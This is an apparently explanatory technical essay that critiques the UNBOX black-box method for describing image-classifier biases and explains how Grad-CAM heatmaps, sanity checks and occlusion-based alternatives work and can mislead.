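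A search stops early if the classifier ranks the target class first for ten images in a row, which is a stricter requirement than the threshold for storing a prompt. If each prompt independently had a 30% chance of success, fewer than 1% of full-length searches would contain ten successes in a row, compared with nearly 40% if the chance were 50%. An early stop is therefore fairly good evidence that the last prompts often make the classifier choose the target class, but not that each of the five descriptors would do so alone.

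Stopping early saves time, but the search may miss other cues. If a reef with fish is enough for ten "snorkel" predictions in a row, the search may stop before any prompt mentions a tube. The store can keep only cues the search has tried, so its words may show that the reef is sufficient but not whether the tube also matters.

### Comparing the words with labels, captions and photographs

Carnemolla and colleagues tested whether UNBOX's five descriptors identified the right class. They used the 30 classes from their DEXTER experiments and ran every search three times.

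They compared UNBOX with DEXTER and with two methods that name a network's internal features. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) describes one of these methods, which needs a list of candidate words and a set of photographs. It first uses CLIP to compute how well each word fits each photograph:

Pᵢⱼ = Iᵢ · Tⱼ

Here Iᵢ is CLIP's vector for photograph i and Tⱼ is its vector for word j. CLIP-Dissect then records how strongly an internal feature of the classifier responds to each photograph, and chooses the word whose column in P is most similar to those responses. If a feature responds strongly to the photographs that fit "wave" and weakly to the others, CLIP-Dissect names it "wave".

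*WWW* (Ahn, Kim and Kim, 2024) also matches features to words by similarity, but it adapts the threshold for accepting a word. It adds maps of where a feature responds and uses Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the features that contributed to it.

CLIP-Dissect and WWW need the classifier's activations as well as photographs. To match UNBOX's five words, Carnemolla and colleagues took four from features in the second-to-last layer and one from the class output. The candidate words were about 20,000 entries from the dictionary database WordNet for CLIP-Dissect and the 80,000 most frequent English words for WWW.

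The researchers compared each method's words with three references:

- In the label test, they used the language model T5-XL to turn the five words and the class labels into vectors, and measured how similar the vectors were.
- In the caption test, they replaced the labels with frequent keywords from captions of 100 training images per class. Another model, LLaVA, wrote the captions.
- In the photograph test, they used the words as search queries and measured how well these matched the ImageNet validation images of the right class.

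| Method | Access | Label: ResNet-50 / ViT | Captions: ResNet-50 / ViT | Photographs: ResNet-50 / ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | Weights and photographs | 0.77 / 0.27 | 0.73 / 0.30 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| WWW | Weights and photographs | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.63 |
| DEXTER | Weights | 0.47 / 0.34 | 0.49 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.36 |
| UNBOX | Output probabilities | 0.64 / 0.49 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.43 |
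| Random words | None | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 |

Carnemolla and colleagues call these figures similarities, but they are probably the proportion of correct matches. The paper calls UNBOX's 0.64 an "accuracy", and 0.03 is what random guessing among 30 classes would achieve. Every label and caption result for CLIP-Dissect and WWW, which needed only one run, also corresponds to a whole number of classes out of 30, such as 23 for 0.77 and 13 for 0.43. If this reading is right, UNBOX's words for ResNet-50 were closest to the correct label in about 19 of the 30 classes.

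All four methods do far better than random words. UNBOX's result is impressive given that it starts from a random object and receives only probabilities. For ViT-B/16, it has the highest score in both the label and caption tests. For ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect leads in all three tests, and UNBOX beats WWW in the label test by roughly one class. That lead is weak evidence that UNBOX is better than WWW, because UNBOX's label result had a standard deviation of 0.09, or nearly three classes, across the three runs.

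UNBOX does less well on the photograph test. It trails WWW by 20 percentage points on ViT-B/16 and by ten on ResNet-50, where Carnemolla and colleagues nevertheless write that it "nearly closes the gap". The actual class labels score 0.90 in this test and the caption keywords 0.76, so even good descriptions don't reach 1.

CLIP-Dissect and WWW had an advantage in the photograph test because they had already used the same validation images to choose their words. CLIP-Dissect may also have had an advantage in the label test. The photographs with the highest "lion" scores are mostly of lions, so the word that fits them best is likely to be "lion" or something close to it. Such a word matches the label, but it doesn't show whether the classifier recognised the lion by its mane or by the grassland.

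It is less clear why CLIP-Dissect does so much worse on ViT-B/16. Carnemolla and colleagues suggest that methods based on internal features may not transfer well between architectures. The class output of a good ViT should still respond mainly to photographs of the class, so the fifth word should remain useful. Perhaps the four feature words were so unrelated to the class that they outweighed the fifth when the researchers combined all five into one text. Separate results for each word would help settle this.

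The comparison with DEXTER doesn't isolate the effect of using gradients either. DEXTER's published version uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older generator than FLUX.1-schnell, and chooses words from BERT's limited vocabulary. UNBOX's advantage may come from better images, a more flexible language model, testing each word separately, or a combination of these.

The three tests compare UNBOX's final words with labels, captions and photographs, none of which depend on the classifier's response to those words. Carnemolla and colleagues checked DEXTER's prompts on newly generated images, but none of the three tests does this for UNBOX's words.

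### What the ablation leaves open

Carnemolla and colleagues removed parts of UNBOX to see how much those parts contributed. They ran this ablation on ten classes and repeated the label, caption and photograph tests. In the table, "stored context" means the store of high-scoring prompts and words.

| Search | Label | Captions | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend only | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Trend and intensity | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
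| Trend, intensity and stored context | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Adding the stored context to the search with trend and intensity improved all three results by at least 30 points. Carnemolla and colleagues conclude that the stored context provides essential long-range structure. That may be true, but they did not test it without the intensity, so it might work just as well alone, or it might depend on the intensity to keep useful words in the prompt for long enough.

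Removing the store affects the choice of final descriptors as well as the search. The full method takes these descriptors from the store after testing each word on its own. Without the store, they must come from somewhere else, such as the last prompt, but the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose them. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a better way of picking the five final words, even if the prompts were no better.

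The effect of the intensity is uncertain as well. It raised the caption result from 0.30 to 0.60, left the label result unchanged and slightly lowered the photograph result. With ten classes, the caption gain probably means three more correct matches. UNBOX's results vary between runs, and the ablation gives no measure of this variation, so the gain could be partly due to chance.

The ten classes in the ablation also seem to have been easy. The full method scored 0.90 on them in the label test, whereas on all 30 classes it scored 0.64 for ResNet-50 and 0.49 for ViT-B/16. If the ablation used ResNet-50 and ten of the same 30 classes, UNBOX matched about nine of those ten but only about ten of the other 20. The stored context might help more or less on the classes that are harder for the search.

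### A biased classifier or a failed search?

Carnemolla and colleagues argue that a low similarity score may reflect real bias in the classifier rather than a weakness of UNBOX. For instance, ViT-B/16 seems to respond to typing scenes when the target is "space bar". Words about typing would then describe the classifier accurately but might not match the label. A method that always returned the class name would get a perfect label score and reveal nothing about this bias.

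The argument is sound, but it also means that the label test cannot distinguish a biased classifier from a failed search, because either would lower the score. If the words for "snorkel" are "reef", "fish" and "wave", the classifier may rely on the sea, or the search may have stopped improving before it reached the tube.

Salient ImageNet labels all five features of the class "howler monkey" as spurious, for example, and many of the class's photographs contain dense foliage. Carnemolla and colleagues report that such textures are hard to put into words, so UNBOX receives a weak or noisy trend and fails to converge. The classifier may well rely on the foliage, but the search does not identify it, so a low score for this class would not mean that UNBOX had found the bias.

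A high score is ambiguous too. If the agents reach the word "snorkel", the diffusion model will probably draw a tube surrounded by water. The classifier may respond only to the water, but "snorkel" still becomes a descriptor and matches the label perfectly.

The published results allow a partial check of the researchers' explanation. The classifier and its biases were the same in all three runs, but the label result for ResNet-50 varied with a standard deviation of nearly three classes, so the search must have caused the variation. A biased classifier might respond to both the tube and the sea, and different runs might find different cues, but even then the score depends partly on where the search happened to go.

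The caption test offers another check on whether bias explains most of the low label scores. Captions of snorkel photographs should often mention water, so a descriptor such as "water" might fail the label test but pass the caption test. If that were common, UNBOX should score higher on captions than on labels. It scores slightly lower, with 0.63 on captions against 0.64 on labels for ResNet-50, and 0.45 against 0.49 for ViT-B/16. These scores don't support the bias explanation, but they don't rule it out either. Words such as "water" and "person" fit several of the 30 classes, including "bathing cap", so they could describe a real bias and still lead to the wrong match in both tests.

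UNBOX's tables give only the average over all 30 classes. Separate results for the 15 spurious-feature classes and the 15 core-feature classes would be more informative. If bias causes the low scores, most of them should fall in the spurious-feature group. Even a clear difference between the groups would need careful interpretation, because the labels come from another network and the objects in the spurious-feature group may be harder to draw or describe.

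The stopping rule could also help. When a search ends after ten target predictions in a row, its prompts clearly work, so words unrelated to the label are worth checking as possible evidence of bias. A search that uses all 1,000 steps without such a streak is more likely to have failed. Carnemolla and colleagues don't report which searches stopped early, but any auditor using UNBOX would know.

The most direct way to check a suspected cue is to generate many new images from a prompt that mentions it and count the classifier's predictions. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, did this with a version of CLIP that they had fine-tuned on ImageNet. Their method finds candidate cues in the classifier's weights, but the check needs only the classifier's predictions. They generated 1,000 images for each prompt. The classifier chose "peafowl" for every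 image generated from "a photo of a peafowl". When the prompt was "firemen and a peafowl", it chose "peafowl" for 5.3% of the images and "fire truck" for 93.4%. This is strong evidence that firemen can trigger the "fire truck" class, unless the diffusion model often added a fire truck that the prompt didn't mention.

Some of their comparisons are harder to interpret. The classifier recognised a Mexican hairless dog in only 47.5% of images from the plain prompt, so it struggled with that class even without an added cue. In the other prompt, the dog lay in the lap of a man reading a newspaper in a chair. "Crossword" predictions rose from 0% to 36.6%, but this prompt added the man and the chair as well as the newspaper, and it changed the dog's position.

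An auditor could test UNBOX's snorkel descriptors in the same way by generating several hundred images from "reef" and removing any that contain a tube. This would add little time to the search, since DEXTER's generator and language model together take about 15 seconds to produce 100 images and a report. If the classifier chooses "snorkel" for many of the remaining images, the descriptor points to a real bias. If it rarely does so but usually chooses "snorkel" for images generated from the class name, the search has missed a better prompt.

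## What a Grad-CAM map of a generated image shows

Suppose ResNet-50 classifies many images generated from the word "reef" as "snorkel", though none contains a snorkel. The classifier could be relying on the water, fish, coral or sunlight. A Grad-CAM map can narrow this down by showing which regions of one image contributed to the snorkel logit. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, and other researchers have since adapted it to transformers.

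### From gradients to a heatmap

The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 produces 2,048 channels, one for each internal feature. Each channel is a 7-by-7 grid that records how strongly its feature responds in each part of the image. ResNet-50 averages each grid to get the single activation φⱼ(x) used to compute the logit.

Let Aⱼ(u) be the activation of feature j in cell u, and Z the number of cells. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class logit with respect to every activation and averages these gradients over each channel:

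αⱼ = (1/Z) Σᵤ ∂fₖ/∂Aⱼ(u)

The weight αⱼ estimates how much the logit rises when feature j becomes slightly more active in a typical cell. Grad-CAM then adds up the channels, using these weights:

Mₖ(u) = Σⱼ αⱼ Aⱼ(u)

A function called ReLU then replaces negative values with zero. The software enlarges the grid to the size of the image and usually rescales the values so that the largest is 1.

In an invented example, a classifier has a 2-by-2 grid and only two channels, one for snorkels and one for water. Their weights for the "snorkel" class are 2 and 1.5, and the constant b is −1. Because the classifier averages over four cells, the gradient in each cell is a quarter of the weight, so α is 0.5 for the snorkel channel and 0.375 for the water channel.

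| Cell | Snorkel channel | Water channel | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (sky) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top right (tube) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom left (waves) | 0 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Bottom right (waves) | 0 | 4 | 1.5 |

The channel averages are 1 and 2, so the logit is 2 × 1 + 1.5 × 2 − 1 = 4. The map adds up to 5, which is the logit minus the constant. The same holds for any network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer, since αⱼ is then wₖⱼ/Z:

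Σᵤ Mₖ(u) = Σⱼ wₖⱼ (1/Z) Σᵤ Aⱼ(u) = Σⱼ wₖⱼ φⱼ(x) = fₖ(x) − bₖ

For ResNet-50, the map before ReLU therefore divides the logit exactly among 49 cells. In the example, the tube has the hottest cell, but the water contributes 3 of the 5 points because it fills two cells. An auditor who looked only at the hottest cell would conclude that the classifier relies mainly on the tube.

The map divides up the logit for one class, so it doesn't show how competing classes affect the probability. To compare two classes, the auditor can subtract the "scuba diver" map from the "snorkel" map before applying ReLU. For ResNet-50, the result shows how much each cell favours "snorkel" over "scuba diver".

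Rescaling also hides how high the score is. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16, a convolutional network, gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probabilities of "boxer" and "tiger cat" fell below 10⁻¹⁶, but the maps for those two classes still highlighted the right animals. The researchers present this as robustness to misleading images. However, a class with a negligible probability can therefore still have a clear map, so an auditor should read the map and the score together.

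### Why a hot cell does not isolate the pixels beneath it

ResNet-50 usually receives images of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell of the map covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. If a snorkel tube is only a few pixels wide, its cell also contains hair, a diving mask and water. Selvaraju and colleagues had the same problem with bicycles. Their maps failed to capture the thin frames even on a finer 14-by-14 grid.

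Each activation also depends on pixels far outside its cell. A filter in the last layer combines neighbouring activations from the layer before, which combine others, and so on back to the image. The pixels that can affect an activation form its receptive field. In ResNet-50, the filters together produce a receptive field more than 400 pixels wide, which is larger than the whole image. Pixels near the centre of the field usually have more influence, but the activation in a cell over the swimmer's face can still depend partly on the sea around it.

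A cell's contribution can change when only pixels elsewhere change, as *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) shows with one image. The researchers read a classifier's prediction separately in each cell of a spider photograph. The cells on the spider predicted "garden spider" and those in the background predicted "spider web". When they masked the spider, the background cells switched to "garden spider", although nothing in their own squares had changed. The same mask also had this effect on an inpainted version of the picture. The researchers suggest that cells near the mask respond to its unnatural outline.

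Features at one part of an object can also carry information about another part, so the activations over a bird's wing may partly encode its head. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) reports this leakage even in models with more local features. The division of ResNet-50's logit is therefore exact for the cells of its last layer but not for the pixels beneath them.

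### Vision transformers and the choice of layer

Grad-CAM can use ViT-B/16's internal values in place of convolutional channels over a grid, which the model lacks. ViT-B/16 divides the image into a 14 by 14 grid of squares, called patches, and represents each patch as a token, a list of 768 numbers. It adds one more token, the class token, that doesn't represent any patch. Twelve blocks then update all 197 tokens, and in each block a step called self-attention combines information from different tokens. The final layer computes the logits from the class token alone.

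To make a map, the auditor takes the tokens at some point in the network, leaves out the class token and arranges the other 196 in a 14-by-14 grid. Each of the 768 positions in a token serves as a channel, and the rest of the calculation is the same as for ResNet-50.

If the auditor takes the tokens after the last block, the map will be blank, because the patch tokens no longer affect the logits and all their gradients are zero. The auditor has to take them from the input of the last self-attention step or earlier, where the patch tokens can still change the class token. At an earlier block, the tokens have mixed less with one another, but more computation lies between them and the logit. A gradient describes that computation only for small changes, so the map may be a poorer approximation.

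Even at a suitable layer, a vision transformer's map doesn't divide the logit exactly, the way ResNet-50's does. Self-attention has combined information from across the image, so a patch may be highlighted because of something elsewhere. The gradients also differ between patches, because the class token draws on some patches more than others, and Grad-CAM averages these differences away.

The choice of layer also matters in convolutional networks. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier convolutional layers located objects progressively less well than maps from the last one. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of such methods, notes that papers often use different layers and thresholds, and recommends that they report these choices. Carnemolla and colleagues show maps for both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 but don't name the layers or explain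 how they adapted the method to the transformer. For ViT-B/16 in particular, maps from another layer might have highlighted other regions.

### Where the map can mislead

Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight for the whole grid. This loses no information in ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, because the gradient there is the same in every cell. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) shows that Grad-CAM maps can be seriously wrong in networks that treat locations differently.

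Suppose that in such a network, water raises the "snorkel" logit when it is in the lower half of an image and lowers it when it is in the upper half, with gradients of +3 and −3. If only the lower half contains water, with an activation of 4, the water adds 12 to the logit. But the average gradient is zero, so the Grad-CAM map is blank.

The map can even highlight the wrong half of the image. If the lower half has a gradient of +5 and an activation of 1, and the upper half has a gradient of −1 and an activation of 4, the lower half adds 5 to the logit and the upper half subtracts 4. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by the average gradient, which is 2, so it gives 2 to the lower half and 8 to the upper half.

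Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by the gradient in its own cell:

Hₖ(u) = Σⱼ [∂fₖ/∂Aⱼ(u)] Aⱼ(u)

In the two examples, this gives the correct contributions, 12 in the first and +5 and −4 in the second. Draelos and Carin prove that the contributions are also correct at the last convolutional layer of any convolutional network that ends in a single fully connected layer. They also prove that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map for networks such as ResNet-50. The UNBOX maps for ResNet-50 therefore avoid this problem if they come from the last convolutional layer, but those for ViT-B/16 may not.

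To measure the difference, Draelos and Carin removed the average pooling from two networks and trained them to recognise 20 kinds of object. Grad-CAM differed from the true contributions for every class. HiResCAM matched them perfectly, but only because Draelos and Carin defined the true contributions by the same formula. Crowd workers also compared 250 pairs of maps from one of the networks. For 18 of the 20 classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be focused on the object, so a map can look more convincing while being less accurate about the classifier.

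Draelos and Carin argue against judging an explanation by how well it covers the object. If a network recognises boats by the water, a correct map highlights the water. But a map that highlights something other than the object can also be wrong. In selected chest scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for abnormalities of the lungs, whereas HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. An auditor using Grad-CAM might have reported a spurious feature that the network did not use.

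ReLU causes a different problem, because it removes evidence against the class. Suppose the 2-by-2 example also has a channel for air tanks, with a weight of −3 for "snorkel" and an activation of 4 in the bottom left cell. That cell now contributes 1.5 − 3 = −1.5, and the logit falls from 4 to 1. After ReLU, the cell has a value of zero, the same as the empty sky. The waves in that cell also disappear from the map, although they still add 1.5 to the logit.

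Selvaraju and colleagues included ReLU because it helps locate objects. Without it, the error rate in drawing a box around the object rose from 59.7% to 75.0%. They also recover the negative evidence by reversing the sign of the gradients before computing the map. In the example, the reversed map would highlight only the cell with the air tank.

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) presents BiCAM, which keeps positive and negative evidence in a single map for vision transformers. The researchers covered an image's 196 patches one by one, starting with either the most or the least important according to the map. A good map should make the score fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. On ImageNet, the difference between the two average scores was 0.382 for BiCAM and 0.369 for AGCAM, an earlier method. BiCAM did better only when the researchers covered the least important patches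 first. We would expect this if keeping the sign mainly helps separate harmful patches from irrelevant ones, although the two methods may differ in other ways.

Finally, a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. Suppose the water channel in the example is two channels, one for blue and one for ripples, with the same activations in every cell. A classifier that gives all the weight to blue would produce the same map as one that gives it all to ripples. But the first would probably give a blue wall a high snorkel score, and the second would not.

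The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes an extreme case. A network learned to distinguish cars from cats using photographs in which every car image, but no cat image, had a small white square in the top left corner. On test images without the square, the Grad-CAM map still peaked in that corner 92% of the time. The map correctly marked where the cue had been during training, but an auditor who saw a highlighted patch of empty sky could not have told that the cue was a white square.

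### Whether the map depends on what the network learned

A heatmap may look sensible only because it follows the outlines in the picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, working back layer by layer from the logits, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing useful about the classes, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

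Grad-CAM passed both tests, since its maps changed when the weights were random and became more disconnected when the labels were random. Guided backpropagation makes detailed pixel maps by discarding negative gradients on the way back through the network. It failed because these maps stayed almost the same with random weights. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the two kinds of map, also failed. Selvaraju and colleagues had recommended it for its fine detail and used it in their studies of whether maps help people judge a classifier, so those results are weaker support for plain Grad-CAM.

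Grad-CAM did not succeed on every measure, however. Adebayo and colleagues also used SSIM, which compares the local structure of two images. By this measure, Grad-CAM maps from an increasingly random network remained about as similar to the originals as the guided maps did. Part of the reason may be that Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, so two of them can have a similar structure even if their peaks differ.

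The choice of test images also affects the outcome of the randomization test. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed the test on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, maps from trained and random networks may look alike because there is little else to highlight. Many generated images are like this, so an auditor running the test should include some busy scenes.

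*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that passing the randomization test is only a minimum requirement. *AgroVisNet* (2026), for example, describes a crop disease classifier whose Grad-CAM maps became almost uniform after the researchers randomized the last part of the network. The original maps therefore depended on the learned weights, but they could still have highlighted the wrong part of a leaf.

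Masking tests measure a map's accuracy more directly. In a deletion test, the researcher removes pixels in order, starting with those the map marks as most important, and records the classifier's score after each step. The average score should be low if the map is accurate. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports averages of 0.486 for Grad-CAM on a ResNet and 0.544 on a DenseNet, another convolutional network. Removing pixels in random order gave 0.498 and 0.508. Grad-CAM was barely better than random order on the ResNet and worse on the DenseNet. Another method, attention rollout, scored 0.221 on a small vision transformer, where random order gave 0.480.

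These results are a serious reason for caution about smooth maps, but they don't show that Grad-CAM highlights random regions. Removing scattered pixels damages texture across the whole image, which may confuse a classifier even when no important region is missing. It is then hard for a map's pixel ranking to do better than a random order. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that the outcome of such tests also depends on the size of the removed patches, what replaces them, and whether the researcher scores the predicted class or the correct one. The comparison with attention rollout changes both the network and the method, so it doesn't show which made the difference.

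*Feature salience* (2026) raises a related concern about other kinds of heatmap. The researchers trained networks on photographs of animals and vehicles, in some cases making lightness a clue to the label. For all but one of the methods they compared, the importance given to lightness depended mainly on how light the test image was, whatever the network had learned. This is only indirect evidence against Grad-CAM, which doesn't divide importance among colour channels, but it is still a reason to be careful with generated images, which often have vivid colours and strong light.

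### From a highlighted background to a biased classifier

In the best-known example of Grad-CAM maps that helped find a real bias, Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 images for each from a search engine. The network did well on other images from the same search but reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested the network was using gender. The researchers then checked the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

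The researchers added male nurses and female doctors while keeping the number of images per class the same, and accuracy on the balanced test set rose to 90%. The new network's maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves. The improvement after rebalancing is stronger evidence of gender bias in the original network than the maps are, because a highlighted face could also reflect age or expression. It is a single comparison, though, and the new photographs may have differed from the old ones in more than gender. The new cues aren't core features, since wearing a coat does not make someone a doctor, but they are less likely to cause mistakes that depend on a person's gender.

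Most audits with such maps are less thorough. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) observes that researchers usually inspect them image by image and assume that people can see the cue. Researchers then often treat a highlighted background as a sign of a bad classifier and a highlighted object as a sign of a good one. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), for instance, treats maps that peak on the hand as direct evidence that its network suppresses the background. Because the receptive fields are wide, that conclusion is too strong without a test that changes the background.

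*Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a highlighted background indicates a problem. The researchers rendered images of 82 German traffic signs. Some training sets showed each sign in its usual surroundings, such as a wildlife warning on a country road, while others used random surroundings. Because the researchers knew exactly which pixels belonged to the sign, they could measure what share of each map's total lay on it. The table gives the average Grad-CAM shares for test images showing signs from the front in their usual surroundings.

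| Network | Trained with random surroundings | Trained with usual surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 0.547 | 0.587 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.815 | 0.687 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.919 | 0.904 |

ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, shows the expected pattern most clearly. The share of the map on the sign fell by 13 points when the surroundings carried information about the sign. The larger ConvNeXt-Small showed the opposite pattern. Across all three camera settings, seven of the nine comparisons matched the expectation, so the share responds to how informative the background is, but not reliably.

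The lower share hardly affected accuracy. On signs in random surroundings, ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 99.75% after training with the usual surroundings and 99.80% after training with random surroundings. On signs in their usual surroundings, it scored 99.86% and 99.85%, respectively. Across all the networks and camera settings, training with the usual surroundings gave a small but consistent advantage on test images that also had them. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that attention to the background is not harmful in itself. Their test images were very easy, though, and relying on surroundings could reduce accuracy more in rain or fog.

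A network may also need the background to detect the sign's outline. When Sielemann and colleagues trained networks on signs of a single shape, the share of attribution on the sign, measured with a masking method called Kernel SHAP, rose by 3 to 8 points. They suggest that the outline no longer helped to tell the signs apart. This explanation is reasonable, but these networks also had only 25 classes to learn instead of 82, which might itself have changed the maps.

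The share of the Grad-CAM total that falls on the sign differs far more between networks than between training sets. It is 92% for ResNet-50 and 55% for ConvNeXt-Small, although both learned from the same images and almost never made a mistake. With Kernel SHAP, the shares are 74% and 66%. No fixed percentage can therefore separate an unbiased classifier from a biased one. An auditor learns more by comparing maps from the same network and method, for example on reef images with and without a swimmer.

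The map of a generated image without a tube needs even more careful interpretation. After rescaling, it has a hot region whenever any cell supports the class, and with no tube in the image, that region has to fall on something else. The map is therefore only a hint about which part of the reef to test.

### Maps from output probabilities alone

Grad-CAM needs a classifier's activations and gradients, so an auditor who receives only output probabilities can run the UNBOX search but cannot compute the maps. Carnemolla and colleagues could compute them for the UNBOX paper because they had the weights of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Maps made with a public network instead would show what that network uses, which may differ from what the audited classifier uses.

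Occlusion is the simplest substitute for Grad-CAM. The auditor covers one patch of the image, submits the altered image and records how far the target probability falls, then repeats this across the image to build a heatmap. Selvaraju and colleagues tried square patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found that 35 pixels gave a good balance between sharp and smooth maps. They also compared occlusion maps with Grad-CAM maps on 2,510 photographs. The average rank correlation was only 0.254, where 1 would mean that both methods ordered the regions identically. This was higher than for most of the alternatives they tried, but an occlusion map may still look quite different from the Grad-CAM map it replaces.

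Covering one patch at a time can miss a cue that appears in several places. Suppose an image has four cells, one showing sky, one showing a tube and two showing water, and the classifier's probability for "snorkel" is 0.6 if any water is visible and 0.1 otherwise. Covering any one cell leaves some water visible, so the probability stays at 0.6 and the occlusion map is blank.

A method called RISE avoids this by covering many cells at once. It creates random masks, submits the image under each one, and gives every cell the average probability over the masks that left it visible. In its simplest form, with mᵢ(u) equal to 1 if mask i leaves cell u visible and 0 otherwise, the value for cell u is

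S(u) = Σᵢ pₖ(x, mᵢ) mᵢ(u) / Σᵢ mᵢ(u)

where pₖ(x, mᵢ) is the target probability for the masked image. In the example, there are six ways to show exactly two of the four cells. Only the pair of sky and tube scores 0.1, and the other five pairs score 0.6. The sky and the tube therefore average 0.43 and each patch of water 0.6, so the map now highlights the water.

RISE needs many masks because each cell's average also depends on which other cells happened to be visible. If the probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3 and each mask shows half the cells, the standard error of a cell's value is about 0.04 with 100 masks and below 0.01 with 4,000. Kernel SHAP also uses randomly masked images, but it fits a weighted sum to the scores instead of averaging them. Sielemann and colleagues used 1,000 masked versions of each image for a 7-by-7 map. Because of the computing time, they tested only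 16,400 images, which took 16.4 million classifier runs per network.

The table gives the number of queries for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Method | Queries for one image | Queries for ten images |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, 32-pixel patches side by side | 50 | 500 |
| Occlusion, 32-pixel patches moved 16 pixels at a time | 170 | 1,700 |
| Kernel SHAP with 1,000 masks | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| RISE with 4,000 masks | 4,000 | 40,000 |
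| Occlusion centred on every pixel | about 50,000 | about 500,000 |

A single RISE map could take more queries than the UNBOX search that produced the image. Coarse occlusion adds few queries, and its 7-by-7 grid is as fine as ResNet-50's Grad-CAM map. An auditor with few queries available could start with occlusion and use RISE's random masks only for images in which no single patch seems to matter.

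When a class's probability is close to 1, a large drop in its logit may barely change the probability. If the snorkel probability p is 0.999, and covering the fish lowers the snorkel logit by 2 without changing the other logits, p falls only to 0.993. The logarithm of p/(1 − p) falls by the full 2, so the logarithm is a better measure of the effect. The auditor can also compare two classes by taking the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which equals the difference between their logits. Both calculations require a service that returns probabilities to enough decimal places.

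Covering part of an image adds a new object, the patch. A grey square on a reef may lower the snorkel score because it hides the fish, or because it has sharp edges that never occur in underwater photographs. A blur has softer edges but may leave the colour of the water visible. The auditor can repeat the test with a grey patch, a blurred one and one filled with the image's average colour. If only the grey square lowers the score, the square itself is more likely to be the cause than the loss of the fish.

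## What the images, maps and words showed in particular classes

Carnemolla and colleagues describe six classes in which UNBOX's generated images, Grad-CAM maps and descriptors seemed to reveal non-causal features, three in ResNet-50 and three in ViT-B/16. The table's last column gives the Salient ImageNet labels for each class's five main features in a third network, the robust ResNet-50.

| Classifier | Class | Reported cue | Salient ImageNet labels |
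|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Snorkel | Water, waves, marine animals | All spurious |
| ResNet-50 | Baseball player | Outdoor sports settings | All spurious |
| ResNet-50 | Daisy | Background vegetation | All core |
| ViT-B/16 | Space bar | Typing scenes | All spurious |
| ViT-B/16 | Horizontal bar | Straight edges of other objects | All spurious |
| ViT-B/16 | Library | Classrooms, notice boards | All core |

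These six chosen cases illustrate the kinds of cue UNBOX can suggest, but they don't show how common such cues are. The researchers tested 30 classes on each of two classifiers, which makes 60 pairs, and ran every search three times. They call the six cases representative, but they don't count how many of the other 54 pairs showed a similar pattern or say whether each cue appeared in all three runs. They also give no count when they write that a cue "often" or "frequently" triggers a class.

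The researchers also say they inspected "high-confidence" images, but they use the same term for the 0.01 threshold at which UNBOX stores a prompt. Some of these images may therefore have had a low probability for the target class.

### What each kind of evidence contributes

The "snorkel" finding may come from images that scored highly without a tube, or from images that had a tube but whose maps highlighted the water. High scores without a tube would be much stronger evidence, because they don't depend on interpreting a coarse map.

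For "baseball player", ResNet-50 seems to respond more to outdoor sports settings than to anything specific to baseball, and confuses the class with others such as soccer. The generated images are the most important evidence here, because if a picture of a soccer match gets a high "baseball player" score, bats and gloves aren't necessary for that score. However, ImageNet-1K has a class for soccer balls but none for soccer players, so if the ball is small or hidden, "baseball player" may be the closest of the 1,000 classes. The players may also contribute as much to the score as the grass does. A map could help separate the effect of the players from that of the grass, but the researchers don't describe what it showed for this class.

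"Library" raises a similar problem, because ImageNet-1K has no class for classrooms or notice boards. Like libraries, classrooms have tables and shelves, and shelves are arguably part of what makes a room a library, so ViT-B/16 could give a classroom a high score while relying entirely on core features. Notice boards are harder to explain this way, unless the classifier responds to rows of paper as it does to rows of books.

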